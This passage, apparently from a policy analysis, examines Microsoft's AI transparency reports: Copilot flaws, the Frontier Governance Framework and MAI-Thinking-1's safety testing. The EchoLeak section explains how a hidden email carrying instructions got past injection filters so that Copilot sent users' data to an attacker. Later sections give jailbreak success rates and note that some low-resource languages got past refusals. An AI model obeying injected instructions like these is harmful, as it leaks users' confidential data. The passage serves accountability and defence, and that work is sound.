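Weapons are among the most frequent subjects, but Microsoft doesn't say how many submissions concerned them. Readers can't get the number from the chart because it sorts cases by result. For example, a report that a chatbot had helped with a chemical weapon might appear under AI-derived harm if the MSRC confirmed it, and under another heading if it didn't.

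Many such reports would not necessarily mean that Microsoft's products often give dangerous help. A researcher might persuade a chatbot to describe a nerve agent in terms found in any encyclopedia, and the bug bar would exclude that. The number of reports the MSRC confirmed would be more useful than the number it received, and Microsoft could publish it without revealing any of their content. The same passage is more specific about prompt injection, where reports increasingly involved coding assistants and attacks hidden in audio, images and QR codes.

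### The missing audit-log entries

Microsoft describes only one reported AI flaw at any length in the 2026 edition. It does not name the people who found it or say when they did, but the details match a flaw that an outside researcher had published a year earlier.

The flaw concerned audit logs, which record who did what in an organization's computer systems. If an employee copies confidential files before leaving for a competitor, the log may be the only proof. Hospitals and other regulated organizations also use these logs to show who viewed sensitive records.

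#### The researcher's account

Zack Korman found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit logging on July 4, 2025, while working on a product for Pistachio, a security training company. He describes it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Normally, when Copilot summarized a file, the log showed that it had opened the file on the user's behalf. When Korman asked Copilot to leave out the link to the file, it still gave the summary, but the log showed no access. This worked on any file, including ones the user had never opened through Copilot.

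Korman noticed the problem by accident, because entries sometimes failed to appear in the log. Causing it took no special skill, so ordinary employees could have left gaps in their employers' logs without knowing it.

Korman reported the flaw immediately. The MSRC marked the report as "reproducing" on July 7, which should have meant it was still confirming the problem, but three days later Copilot's behavior had already changed. When Korman asked why, the MSRC moved the report to "develop", its label for work on a fix, without explaining. On August 2, it said a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that Korman could publish the next day.

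Korman and Microsoft then disagreed about whether to tell customers. Korman expected Microsoft to issue a CVE, a public identification number that lets organizations look up a known flaw. Microsoft replied that it assigns these numbers "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that it would install this fix automatically. After Korman pointed to the company's written policy, Microsoft explained that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this follows the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. In a call on August 14, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

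Korman published the account on August 19, according to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), an article on the specialist site Office 365 IT Pros. The article describes the flaw slightly more narrowly, as a gap in the contents of the audit records. The AI Incident Database (2025), a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the flaw as Incident 1218.

Pistachio sells security products, so it benefits from attention to a flaw like this one, but Microsoft later confirmed the central finding. Korman's criticism of the secrecy also seems fair, because an automatically installed fix prevents new gaps in the log but doesn't help an organization that has already relied on an incomplete log in an investigation or a lawsuit.

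#### Microsoft's account

In the 2026 edition, Microsoft calls the problem a "novel AI-related issue" that tested its response to security problems. It confirms that attackers could have used Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the Unified Audit Log, which covers activity across Microsoft 365. It also provides details Korman could not have had. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, and Microsoft analyzed over 90 million security logs from it to find customers who might have been affected. It found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Microsoft then repaired the logging.

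This is the most useful incident account in the three editions, because it names the product, explains what failed and describes the investigation. It also omits most of what Korman criticized:

| | Korman's account | The 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 4 to August 18, 2025 | None |
| Severity | "Important" | None |
| Could it happen by accident? | Yes | Describes only attackers |
| Earlier report | About a year before | Calls the issue "novel" |
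| Notice to customers | None planned | Not mentioned |
| Extent of actual misuse | Unknown | No evidence of any in over 90 million logs |

The most serious omission may be an earlier report of the same flaw. In an update, Korman says that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year before. If so, Microsoft could have fixed it in 2024. The flaw would also have been causing gaps in logs during ordinary use that year, yet Microsoft says no incident in 2024 came from a malfunction or benign use. Both can be true only if Microsoft didn't regard the gaps as an incident.

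The finding that nobody exploited the flaw is reassuring but hard to interpret. Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to open, so a dishonest employee who used the trick would have looked much like an honest one who didn't want a link. Even a careful search might miss such misuse, and Microsoft doesn't explain what its investigators looked for.

Microsoft also doesn't say whether it notified the customers it identified, or whether it gave them the missing entries from its other logging system. Providing those entries might have solved much of the compliance problem Korman described. The flaw would fit best under repudiation on the chart of cases, which covers acting without leaving proof. That category accounts for 0.1% of the cases, probably a single case.

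### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a more dangerous flaw in the same product. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack that began with an email to a Copilot user. The email contained instructions for the assistant and text about a subject employees often ask about, such as how to take a leave of absence. The victim didn't have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot about that subject, the assistant found the email among its search results and followed the instructions. It collected sensitive information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's server.

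Microsoft had filters to catch prompt injection, but the researchers got past them by writing the email as if it were meant for a person, with no mention of Copilot or AI. They then defeated safeguards that remove suspicious links and images and restrict where a page can send data. Microsoft describes layered defenses of this kind in its transparency reports.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, as its bug bar requires for data theft that needs no action by the user. It also assigned a CVE number and published an advisory, even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers did not need to do anything. The need for customer action therefore can't explain why Microsoft handled Korman's audit-log flaw differently. The severity rating probably does, but outsiders can't check the rating of Korman's flaw because the AI bug bar has no entry for missing log records.

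Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. By that account, researchers had demonstrated the vulnerability, but there were no known victims. It is still relevant to the claim about 2024 because it shows how an attacker can exploit a victim's normal use of Copilot.

### Emails marked confidential

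Organizations can label emails as confidential and set rules that stop Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, a coding error, not an attack, caused Copilot Chat to summarize labeled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite those rules. Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Britain's National Health Service was among the organizations that flagged it internally. Microsoft had not said how many organizations the error affected.

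Microsoft notified administrators through a service advisory, but not all of them noticed. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that its writer, who runs an affected Microsoft 365 system, learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. The fix had arrived by then, and in a test with a confidential email about an invented project, Copilot said that it could find a reference but could not disclose the contents.

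Microsoft said that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorized to see, according to UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails*. This is plausible, since people can normally read their own drafts and sent messages. An AI-generated entry in the public AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, is harsher. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) describes the result as privacy breaches.

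"Privacy breaches" seems too strong without evidence that an unauthorized person read anything. But Microsoft's defense omits that its customers had set a rule about what the AI could process, and the AI processed material the rule excluded. This was clearly a malfunction during benign use. If Microsoft would not count such a failure as an incident, its claim about 2024 excludes much of what customers would want to know.

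### Which events Microsoft mentions

Another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), another AI-generated entry, reports that attackers could use specially written web addresses to steal emails and authentication codes. The security company Varonis discovered the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix.

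| Event | Microsoft knew by | Fix | Public account | Mentioned in the transparency reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 11, 2025 | Not in the 2025 edition's account of incidents or in the 2026 edition |
| Audit-log flaw | July 2025 at the latest | August 2025 | August 19, 2025 | Yes, in the 2026 edition, without a date or the finder's name |
| Emails marked confidential | January 21, 2026 | From early February 2026 | February 2026 | No |
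| SearchLeak | Not stated | By mid-June 2026 | June 2026 | No |

These four events all concern one family of workplace products, and all became public because somebody outside Microsoft described them, so they are not a representative sample of Copilot's problems. They are still a fair test of whether the transparency reports inform readers of prominent failures, and someone who relied on the reports would know about one of the four.

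Timing explains little of this. EchoLeak became public only nine days before the 2025 edition, which may have been too late to add it, but the 2026 edition doesn't mention it either. The MSRC figures in the 2026 edition stop at the end of 2025, so its chart leaves out the two events from 2026, but other parts of the edition cover product releases as late as August 2026.

Microsoft describes only one event, and it is the one that best displays its investigative work. To describe EchoLeak, Microsoft would have had to explain how a single email got past several safeguards. The confidential-email error would have raised the question of why Microsoft's tests missed it. Microsoft may have had other reasons for its choice, but it doesn't give any.

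The outside accounts also report how long Microsoft took to fix each problem, which the MSRC figures leave out. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about six weeks to fix the audit-log flaw. Two examples are too few to show whether it is usually fast or slow. The MSRC presumably has the dates for all its cases. If it published them, readers could use its severity ratings to check whether Microsoft fixes the worst flaws first.

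Keeping a flaw secret makes sense while customers are still exposed to it. Describing EchoLeak in February 2025 would have helped attackers. That concern no longer applied when the 2026 edition appeared, because Microsoft had fixed both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and both had public CVE entries.

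## What the reports say about frontier risk

Frontier risk concerns much larger harm than the Copilot flaws, which exposed emails and files or left gaps in records. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Microsoft's rules for frontier risk are in its Frontier Governance Framework, published between the first two transparency reports. The 2026 report is the first to cover a full year under the Framework, but its chapters on risk, testing and release give no results from applying it to any model.

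### How the Framework works

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behavior at scale.

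The basic procedure is the same in both versions:

1. Microsoft runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, on its most advanced models. This "leading indicator assessment" is meant to give early warning.
2. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", experts carry out a deeper assessment. They try to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by training it further on the dangerous task or connecting it to useful tools.
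3. They rate the model as low, medium, high or critical on each tracked capability, before any safeguards.
4. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and tightens security until the risk is medium or low. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.
5. Executive officers, or people they choose, decide whether to release the model.

The table condenses Microsoft's definitions of the four levels.

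| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer or only public information | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan an attack | Does a few basic tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks, such as phishing | Does tasks of a few hours but needs help with complex errors |
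| High | Gives an expert real help with a new threat, or a person with a science education real help with a known one | Gives a low- to medium-skilled attacker real help with highly disruptive attacks | Does several days of general work, or most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert real help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert beat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

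Applying these levels takes a lot of judgment because Microsoft doesn't put a number on "meaningful uplift", its term for the "real help" in the table.

In both versions, Microsoft says it will publicly share information about a model's capabilities, the relevant evaluations and "the model's risk classification". It may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. Microsoft doesn't promise to do so in the annual transparency report, so a report that omits the risk level doesn't by itself break the promise. The model's documentation is the obvious place to look for this information.

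### Loss of control and the 2026 update

In the trends chapter of the 2026 edition, Microsoft says it updated the Framework "to address loss of control risks". In the governance chapter, it says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Both statements could be true, though it is odd to address a new risk without changing policy.

The updated Framework defines loss of control and adds it to the list of tracked capabilities, but the appendix has no thresholds for it or for harmful manipulation. For each, Microsoft writes only that it is "studying and progressing methods" and researching how to evaluate models before deployment. The main text requires a rating for every tracked capability, but a team rating a model for loss of control would have no thresholds to compare its results with. The trends chapter makes the update sound more complete than it is, since the addition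 created no new test that a model could fail and in that sense left operational policy unchanged.

The statement about operational policy is harder to reconcile with the other changes:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that get the first assessment | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities or is optimizing for them, and any that used more than 10^26 calculations in pre-training | Those that frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act cover, plus heavily fine-tuned models |
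| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general ability, or a lead over them in most | No definition |
| When Microsoft repeats a deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk |
| Review of the Framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, for all material revisions |
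| Choice of outside evaluators | No rule on who decides | Internal experts independent of the model's developers decide |

Some of these changes make the Framework stricter and others make it looser. The schedule for deeper assessments, which looks like operational policy, became looser. A model that Microsoft assessed in January used to need another deeper assessment by July, but now it may never need another if its risk doesn't materially change. Microsoft still does the first, simpler assessment every six months, which limits the risk if people find better ways of using an old model.

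Microsoft may mean that the new text records what its teams were already doing. The new schedule would also have changed nothing in practice if no model had yet reached a deeper assessment. Microsoft doesn't say in the 2026 edition whether any has.

### Where the editions mention frontier risk

The 2024 edition came out nine months before the Framework, but it touched on frontier risk in its plans for outside testing.

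Microsoft introduced the Framework in seven sentences in the governance chapter of the 2025 edition. These sentences cover the policy's origin and purpose, its connection to the rest of the company's AI governance, and plans to update it. They don't name the three tracked capabilities or the four risk levels, which readers have to look up in the Framework.

The 2026 edition has more passages, but most are short:

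| Part of the 2026 edition | What Microsoft reports |
|---|---|
| Trends: agents | Agents can increase the risk that people lose effective control. Microsoft has updated the Framework. |
| Trends: misuse | More capable models could help attackers find software flaws and strike critical infrastructure. Microsoft has joined Project Glasswing, which aims to protect software from this. |
| Trends: regulation | Microsoft contributes to guidelines on advanced cyber risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. |
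| Governance | Microsoft describes the Framework's purpose, its link to the Responsible AI Standard and the 2026 update. |
| Measurement | Microsoft has put more emphasis on tests of offensive cyber abilities and added benchmarks of biology research. It also works with specialist outside testers. |
| Release | Cyber misuse is among the main risks of MAI-Thinking-1. |
| After release | CBRN risks are among the most frequent subjects of reports to the MSRC. |
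| Work with others | Forum members share information and have agreed on best practices for biological, cyber and behavioral risks. Microsoft helps fund laboratory research on biological threats. |

The biological research funded by the Forum's grants is one of the more concrete items. Scientists run hands-on experiments to explore how AI might contribute to a biological threat and whether safeguards work. These experiments matter because a model's written answers can't show whether someone could follow them successfully in a laboratory. Microsoft doesn't report any findings from the grants in this passage.

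### How much space each kind of harm gets

The word count below gives a rough measure of the balance. It covers the main text and boxes in the 2026 edition's first two chapters, on trends and on how Microsoft develops and releases AI, but not headings, pull quotes or captions.

A sentence counts as frontier content if it names the Framework, a capability the Framework tracks, or a similar danger such as serious cyberattacks or threats to national security. The whole sentence counts, even if half of it is about something else. For everyday harms, the count includes only four passages that deal with them throughout. "Everyday" describes how people encounter a harm, not how serious it is, since these passages also cover child sexual abuse images and suicide.

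| Content | Approximate words |
|---|---|
| All frontier sentences in the two chapters | 500 |
| Case study of the MAI-Image models | 1,370 |
| Case study of Copilot Health | 690 |
| Trend passage on conversational AI | 290 |
| Box on the Sensitive Interactions Policy | 60 |
| **Total for the four everyday passages** | **2,400** |

Everyday harms get almost five times as much space as frontier risk, even though the counting method favors frontier risk. The count also leaves out scattered sentences on inaccurate answers, scams and other everyday problems, so the real gap is wider. Searching for the word "frontier" would be quicker but misleading, because Microsoft also uses it for its early-access program and for new features such as memory.

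The 2026 edition gives everyday harms more space than frontier risk in its examples of testing and release, but not in its governance chapter. The frontier sentences in that chapter total about 185 words, three times as many as the box on sensitive interactions. The seven in the 2025 edition's governance chapter total 177, so the Framework gets about the same space in both editions. The frontier content is mostly about policies and partnerships, and the closest it comes to a finding is the sentence on reports about CBRN risks, which contains no number.

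### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is a good test of how Microsoft handles frontier risk because it is a general reasoning model that the company built itself. Microsoft AI, the division that makes the MAI models, released it on June 2, 2026, according to the division's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). At first, only selected customers could use it. It was in public preview by August 12, when the company updated its announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

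The transparency report has a box of just over 100 words on the model. In it, Microsoft names three of the main risks (harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse) and describes the gradual release, but gives no results.

The June version of Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has no safety results either and refers readers to the technical paper. Under "Acceptable use policy", the card states that the provider has not supplied the information.

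#### What the technical paper contains

The technical paper, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is much more useful. It reports three kinds of safety test.

Microsoft AI checked whether MAI-Thinking-1 declined dangerous requests and still answered harmless ones. It compared the results with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories. MAI-Thinking-1 did better in five, with CBRN among the largest gains.

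The developers also turned about 2,500 harmful scenarios into roughly 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt or use several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

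MAI-Thinking-1 performed about as well as competing models. But more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks worked, so a determined person would probably get past its refusals eventually.

In the last kind of test, Microsoft AI's own red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in fifteen rounds, mostly in English. After fixes, the attack success rate in the priority categories fell by roughly 22% overall. The drop was about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. The overall figure is close to the lowest category figure, so mental health attacks probably made up most of the total or other categories improved less. Microsoft AI doesn't give the starting rates or a separate figure for weapons or cyberattacks.

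Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms tested the model separately. Their work covered cyber misuse, automated attacks, mental health and languages. They found that in Yoruba, Khmer, Malay and other languages, the model would provide content that it reliably refused to provide in English. Microsoft AI translated successful English attacks for safety training and says this closed much of the gap in the languages it targeted.

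#### Refusals and dangerous capabilities

These tests mainly measure whether the model refuses, whereas the Framework's ratings depend on what a model could help someone do before any safeguards are applied. In the same paper, Microsoft AI says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". An uplift test compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

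Readers can use the paper's results to estimate how often attackers get through, but not how much dangerous help those attackers would then receive. Suppose two models each refuse 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, but one knows only what is in an encyclopedia, while the other can correct a trained biologist's mistakes. A successful jailbreak would be far more serious on the second model, even though their refusal scores are the same.

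Tests of agentic risks also have a gap. The transparency report names these risks as a focus, but Microsoft AI's internal red team did not test the model's use of tools as an agent. Microsoft also mentions broader testing before the public preview, which may have covered this. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft's catalogue page for customers, still warns that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without human oversight or other outside controls. The warning is useful, but it leaves customers responsible for a risk that the transparency report presents as one Microsoft was working on.

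None of the model card, the catalogue page, or the paper's chapters on evaluation and red teaming gives the model a risk level. The catalogue page refers to a section 2.5 that is missing from the page and the June card. That section probably comes from a longer card, which might contain a risk level.

#### Why the model may have no rating

MAI-Thinking-1 may not have needed a rating. Under the 2025 version of the Framework, only a model with frontier capabilities goes on to the deeper assessment that produces one. In the technical paper's main comparison, MAI-Thinking-1 trailed the best rival on each of the eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, by 1.9 to 29.1 percentage points. Microsoft AI says the model "does not lead the field". Under the 2025 definition, it would almost certainly not have needed a rating. The current version doesn't define frontier capabilities, so outsiders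 can't tell whether Microsoft still applies the same test.

The model may not even have needed the first assessment. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 calculations

That is about a fourteenth of the 10^26 in the 2025 version, and somewhat below the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards. That stage could have pushed the total over the EU threshold, though probably not over 10^26.

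The missing rating could therefore be consistent with the Framework. But Microsoft could have said in one sentence either that the model was out of scope or that the first assessment found no frontier capabilities. Without that, outsiders can't distinguish a model that didn't need a rating from one whose rating Microsoft hasn't published. Microsoft AI adds to the confusion by advertising MAI-Thinking-1 as "frontier-class" in its tier.

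Another weakness of the old definition is that it compared a model with its rivals, although the danger depends on what the model can do. If the leading models can already help with a serious cyberattack, a model slightly behind them may be able to as well, but it wouldn't have triggered a deeper assessment. Microsoft could reasonably reply that such a model adds little danger if better ones are available with weak safeguards, but this argument is less convincing if developers have restricted the better ones.

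OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is an example of the missing kind of disclosure. It describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High capability in Cybersecurity". MAI-Thinking-1 was five points behind GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 29 points behind on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. These scores don't measure how well either model can attack a computer system, and OpenAI and Microsoft define "High" differently, so an outsider can't work out Microsoft's rating by comparing the two models.

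### A cyber model with more detail

Microsoft has disclosed more about a smaller model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which finds and repairs software flaws as part of MDASH, a Microsoft security system that combines several models. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft mentions MDASH but doesn't include MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in its examples of recent models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), a model card from July, describes how the AI Red Team tested the model's ability to write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure, develop attacks from start to finish and carry out long tasks. The testers worked in an isolated network. They also used more than a million jailbreak conversations to look for ways around the safeguards.

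The card includes some results on public benchmarks. On its own, the model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit flaws in real web applications. It scored zero in all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks. An outside assessor found no critical problems. Microsoft AI doesn't name the assessor or say whether it found less severe ones.

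The zeros are reassuring, but Microsoft designed the model to work with others. When it replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with this one, the system's score on CyberGym, a test of real software flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. Abilities that look weak in one model can be much stronger in a system, which is why the Framework calls for testing models connected to tools and other models. Microsoft limits access to approved MDASH customers, which is sensible because the model could help attackers as well as defenders.

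Even this card doesn't rate the model's cyber risk as low, medium, high or critical, but it shows that Microsoft can publish results on dangerous capabilities without giving attackers instructions.

### What is missing from the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition's account of risk, testing and release leaves out most of what a reader would need to see the Framework at work:

- **Capability results.** Microsoft doesn't report how any model performed against the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy.
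- **Risk levels.** No model has a published Framework rating, before or after safeguards. Microsoft assessed MAI-Image-2's risk as "low", but that was a judgment about harmful images.
- **Security of model weights.** For high-risk models, the Framework requires encrypted weights, restricted access and protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. The edition mentions better control of passwords and sensitive data in AI development, but doesn't say how well Microsoft protects the weights.
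- **Decisions.** Microsoft doesn't say how many models received the first assessment, how many went on to the deeper one, or whether executives ever delayed, restricted or paused one.

Security is the hardest of these to disclose, because a detailed account could help a thief. In the current Framework, Microsoft says it benchmarks its security against a scale of levels from RAND, an American research organization. It could therefore state which level it has reached, or which an auditor has confirmed, without describing its defenses. Microsoft also admits there that it needs "further work and investment" before it can effectively secure models with a critical rating. Readers of the 2026 edition would benefit from knowing how far that work has progressed.

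Microsoft could much more easily publish how many assessments and decisions it has made. If it had assessed six models and found that none needed a deeper look, saying so would reveal nothing dangerous and would explain why there are no ratings.

### Whether the balance suits Microsoft

There is a good case for giving everyday harms more space, because most of Microsoft's customers use AI to write, search, program or ask about their health. They are far more likely to encounter a wrong answer or a privacy failure than an attempt to build a weapon. A report for these customers should explain the risks they can do something about.

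Microsoft also relies heavily on other developers' models. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article about MAI-Thinking-1, calls the company "still a major reseller of other companies' AI models". Copilot Cowork, for example, runs on Anthropic's models. The original developers know more about how they trained their models and can test them before adding safeguards. If Microsoft repeated all their tests, it might spend a lot of money and learn little. The Framework reflects this division of work by mainly covering models that Microsoft develops itself.

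This argument has become weaker as Microsoft has built more models of its own, because no other developer can publish frontier risk results for them. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without learning from another company's model, and used about 8,000 advanced chips for the main training run. In the technical paper, Microsoft AI calls the model "a starting point" and plans to work at larger scales. A later model could easily meet the conditions for a deeper assessment even if this one didn't, so it would help to see the process working before then.

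Microsoft is also responsible for the models it resells. A company that runs another developer's model on its own computers can monitor misuse, restrict customers and protect its copy, and the original developer may not be able to do all of this. Yet the Framework requires an assessment of another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is almost half the estimate for the main training of MAI-Thinking-1, so ordinary customization would use far less. The 2026 edition doesn't explain whether Microsoft checks the original developer's frontier tests before offering a model, or what it would do if it disagreed with them.

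The argument about customers also has limits, because people who never use Copilot could be harmed by a cyberattack or weapon that one of Microsoft's models helped someone develop. They have no contract with the company and can't choose a safer supplier, so public reporting may matter more to them than to customers.

Giving frontier risk less space seems defensible, but leaving out assessment results does not. Microsoft could keep its long passages on health questions and image generators and add a table with one row for each of its most capable models. Each row could list the assessments Microsoft carried out, the rating for each tracked capability, the main safeguards and the release decision. For MAI-Thinking-1, the row might contain only "below the threshold for deeper assessment".

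## Outside certificates, legal disclosures and resident assessors

Readers have to take Microsoft's word for its review counts and harm rates, and they would have to do the same for frontier ratings of its models if it published them. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft also cites outsiders' examinations of its work and disclosures it made to the public, a regulator or an international body. The table adds California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models that the edition's discussion of regulation leaves out.

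| Evidence | Who produces it | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An outside auditor | Microsoft | A list of certified products |
| Tests by outside firms and government institutes | The testers | Microsoft | The number of testers |
| EU training-data summaries | Microsoft | The public | The whole summary |
| EU model documentation | Microsoft | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | A model card, if Microsoft publishes one |
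| California AB 2013 data summaries | Microsoft | The public | The whole summary |
| California SB 53 reports | The developer | The public and the state | Probably nothing required of Microsoft so far |
| Hiroshima process report | Microsoft | The OECD | The whole report |

Only the auditor and the testers examine what Microsoft does. The other documents are Microsoft's own statements.

### ISO/IEC 42001

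ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A management system is the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to control its work. To get a certificate, a company must define who is responsible for AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor reads the company's policies and records, interviews employees and checks samples of their work. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

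The auditor doesn't have to attack a model or measure how often it gives harmful answers. Suppose a company's rule is to release a chatbot only if fewer than 5% of its test answers are harmful. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, recorded the result and followed the rule. But the standard doesn't set that limit, so a company with a 1% limit could receive the same certificate.

Microsoft lists nine certified products in the 2026 edition:

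- Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for office work
- Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, for building AI and other software
- Microsoft Security Copilot
- Dragon Copilot, its version for radiologists, and Copilot Health

The list contains no models, so it omits MAI-Thinking-1 and the MAI-Image models. It also omits Bing Image Creator and the general consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft introduces the list with the word "including", so it may have certified other products.

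Microsoft 365 Copilot is on the list even though EchoLeak and the audit-log flaw both affected it. A company can have a sound process for receiving and fixing reports and still release software with serious flaws. The auditor can have seen at most about four months of real use of Copilot Health, because its first users got access in May 2026 and the edition came out in September.

Microsoft also says it is one of the few companies to certify such a wide range of AI systems through "a single, converged audit framework". It doesn't explain the term, which probably means one set of controls and evidence covers several products. This would save work and make the products easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the auditor looked at each one more closely.

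The edition doesn't name the auditor, give the dates of the certificates or include any audit findings, such as how many failures to meet the standard the auditor found. Certification bodies normally give their detailed reports to the client, not the public. Microsoft shares some audit documents with customers through its Service Trust Portal, where they may have to sign in and accept a nondisclosure agreement. Customers may therefore learn more than other readers, but they may not be free to share it.

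### Training-data summaries and model cards

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes a way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk".

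Microsoft has signed this code, according to Microsoft AI's data summary for MAI-Thinking-1. In July 2026 it signed a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content. Microsoft says that MAI-Image-1 qualified as a general-purpose model and that the company was among the first to publish both a data summary and a model card under the transparency chapter.

The Act requires the public data summary. The code's transparency chapter is mainly about a longer form that companies keep for regulators and for businesses using the model, and it only encourages them to publish that information. Microsoft therefore disclosed more than it had to by publishing a model card.

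These disclosures can fill gaps. When Microsoft announced MAI-Image-1, the data behind it was unknown, according to *MAI-Image-1*, an article on the German technology site heise online. A data summary followed, but readers of the 2026 edition may have trouble finding it. One endnote labeled as the data summary for MAI-Image-1 links to the summary for Phi-4, a different model. An earlier endnote gives another link.

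#### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. The law lists 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), including the types and number of data points, whether developers bought or licensed the data, and whether they used synthetic (AI-generated) data. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes personal information (Goodwin, 2025).

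The law allows widely different levels of detail. OpenAI published a short summary that touches on all 12 categories, while Anthropic used a more structured format. Before the deadline, Microsoft published summaries for the models it considered in scope, and it names MAI-Image-1 and Phi-4-Reasoning as examples. It doesn't list all the models in scope, so readers of the edition can't check whether any are missing.

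Microsoft has continued to publish these documents for newer models. The *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary*, for example, seems to use one form for both jurisdictions, with the European headings and some extra questions for California.

At least one outside group, the Irish AI accountability research group AIAL, has graded a Microsoft disclosure. *MAI-Image-2* (2026) evaluates the summary that Microsoft published on the day it released the model of that name. AIAL gave the summary about 85% for transparency and 82% for usefulness, but only 46% for clarity in the section on general information. The scores measure how well Microsoft filled in the form. Checking whether its answers are true would require access to the training data.

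#### What the MAI-Thinking-1 summary contains

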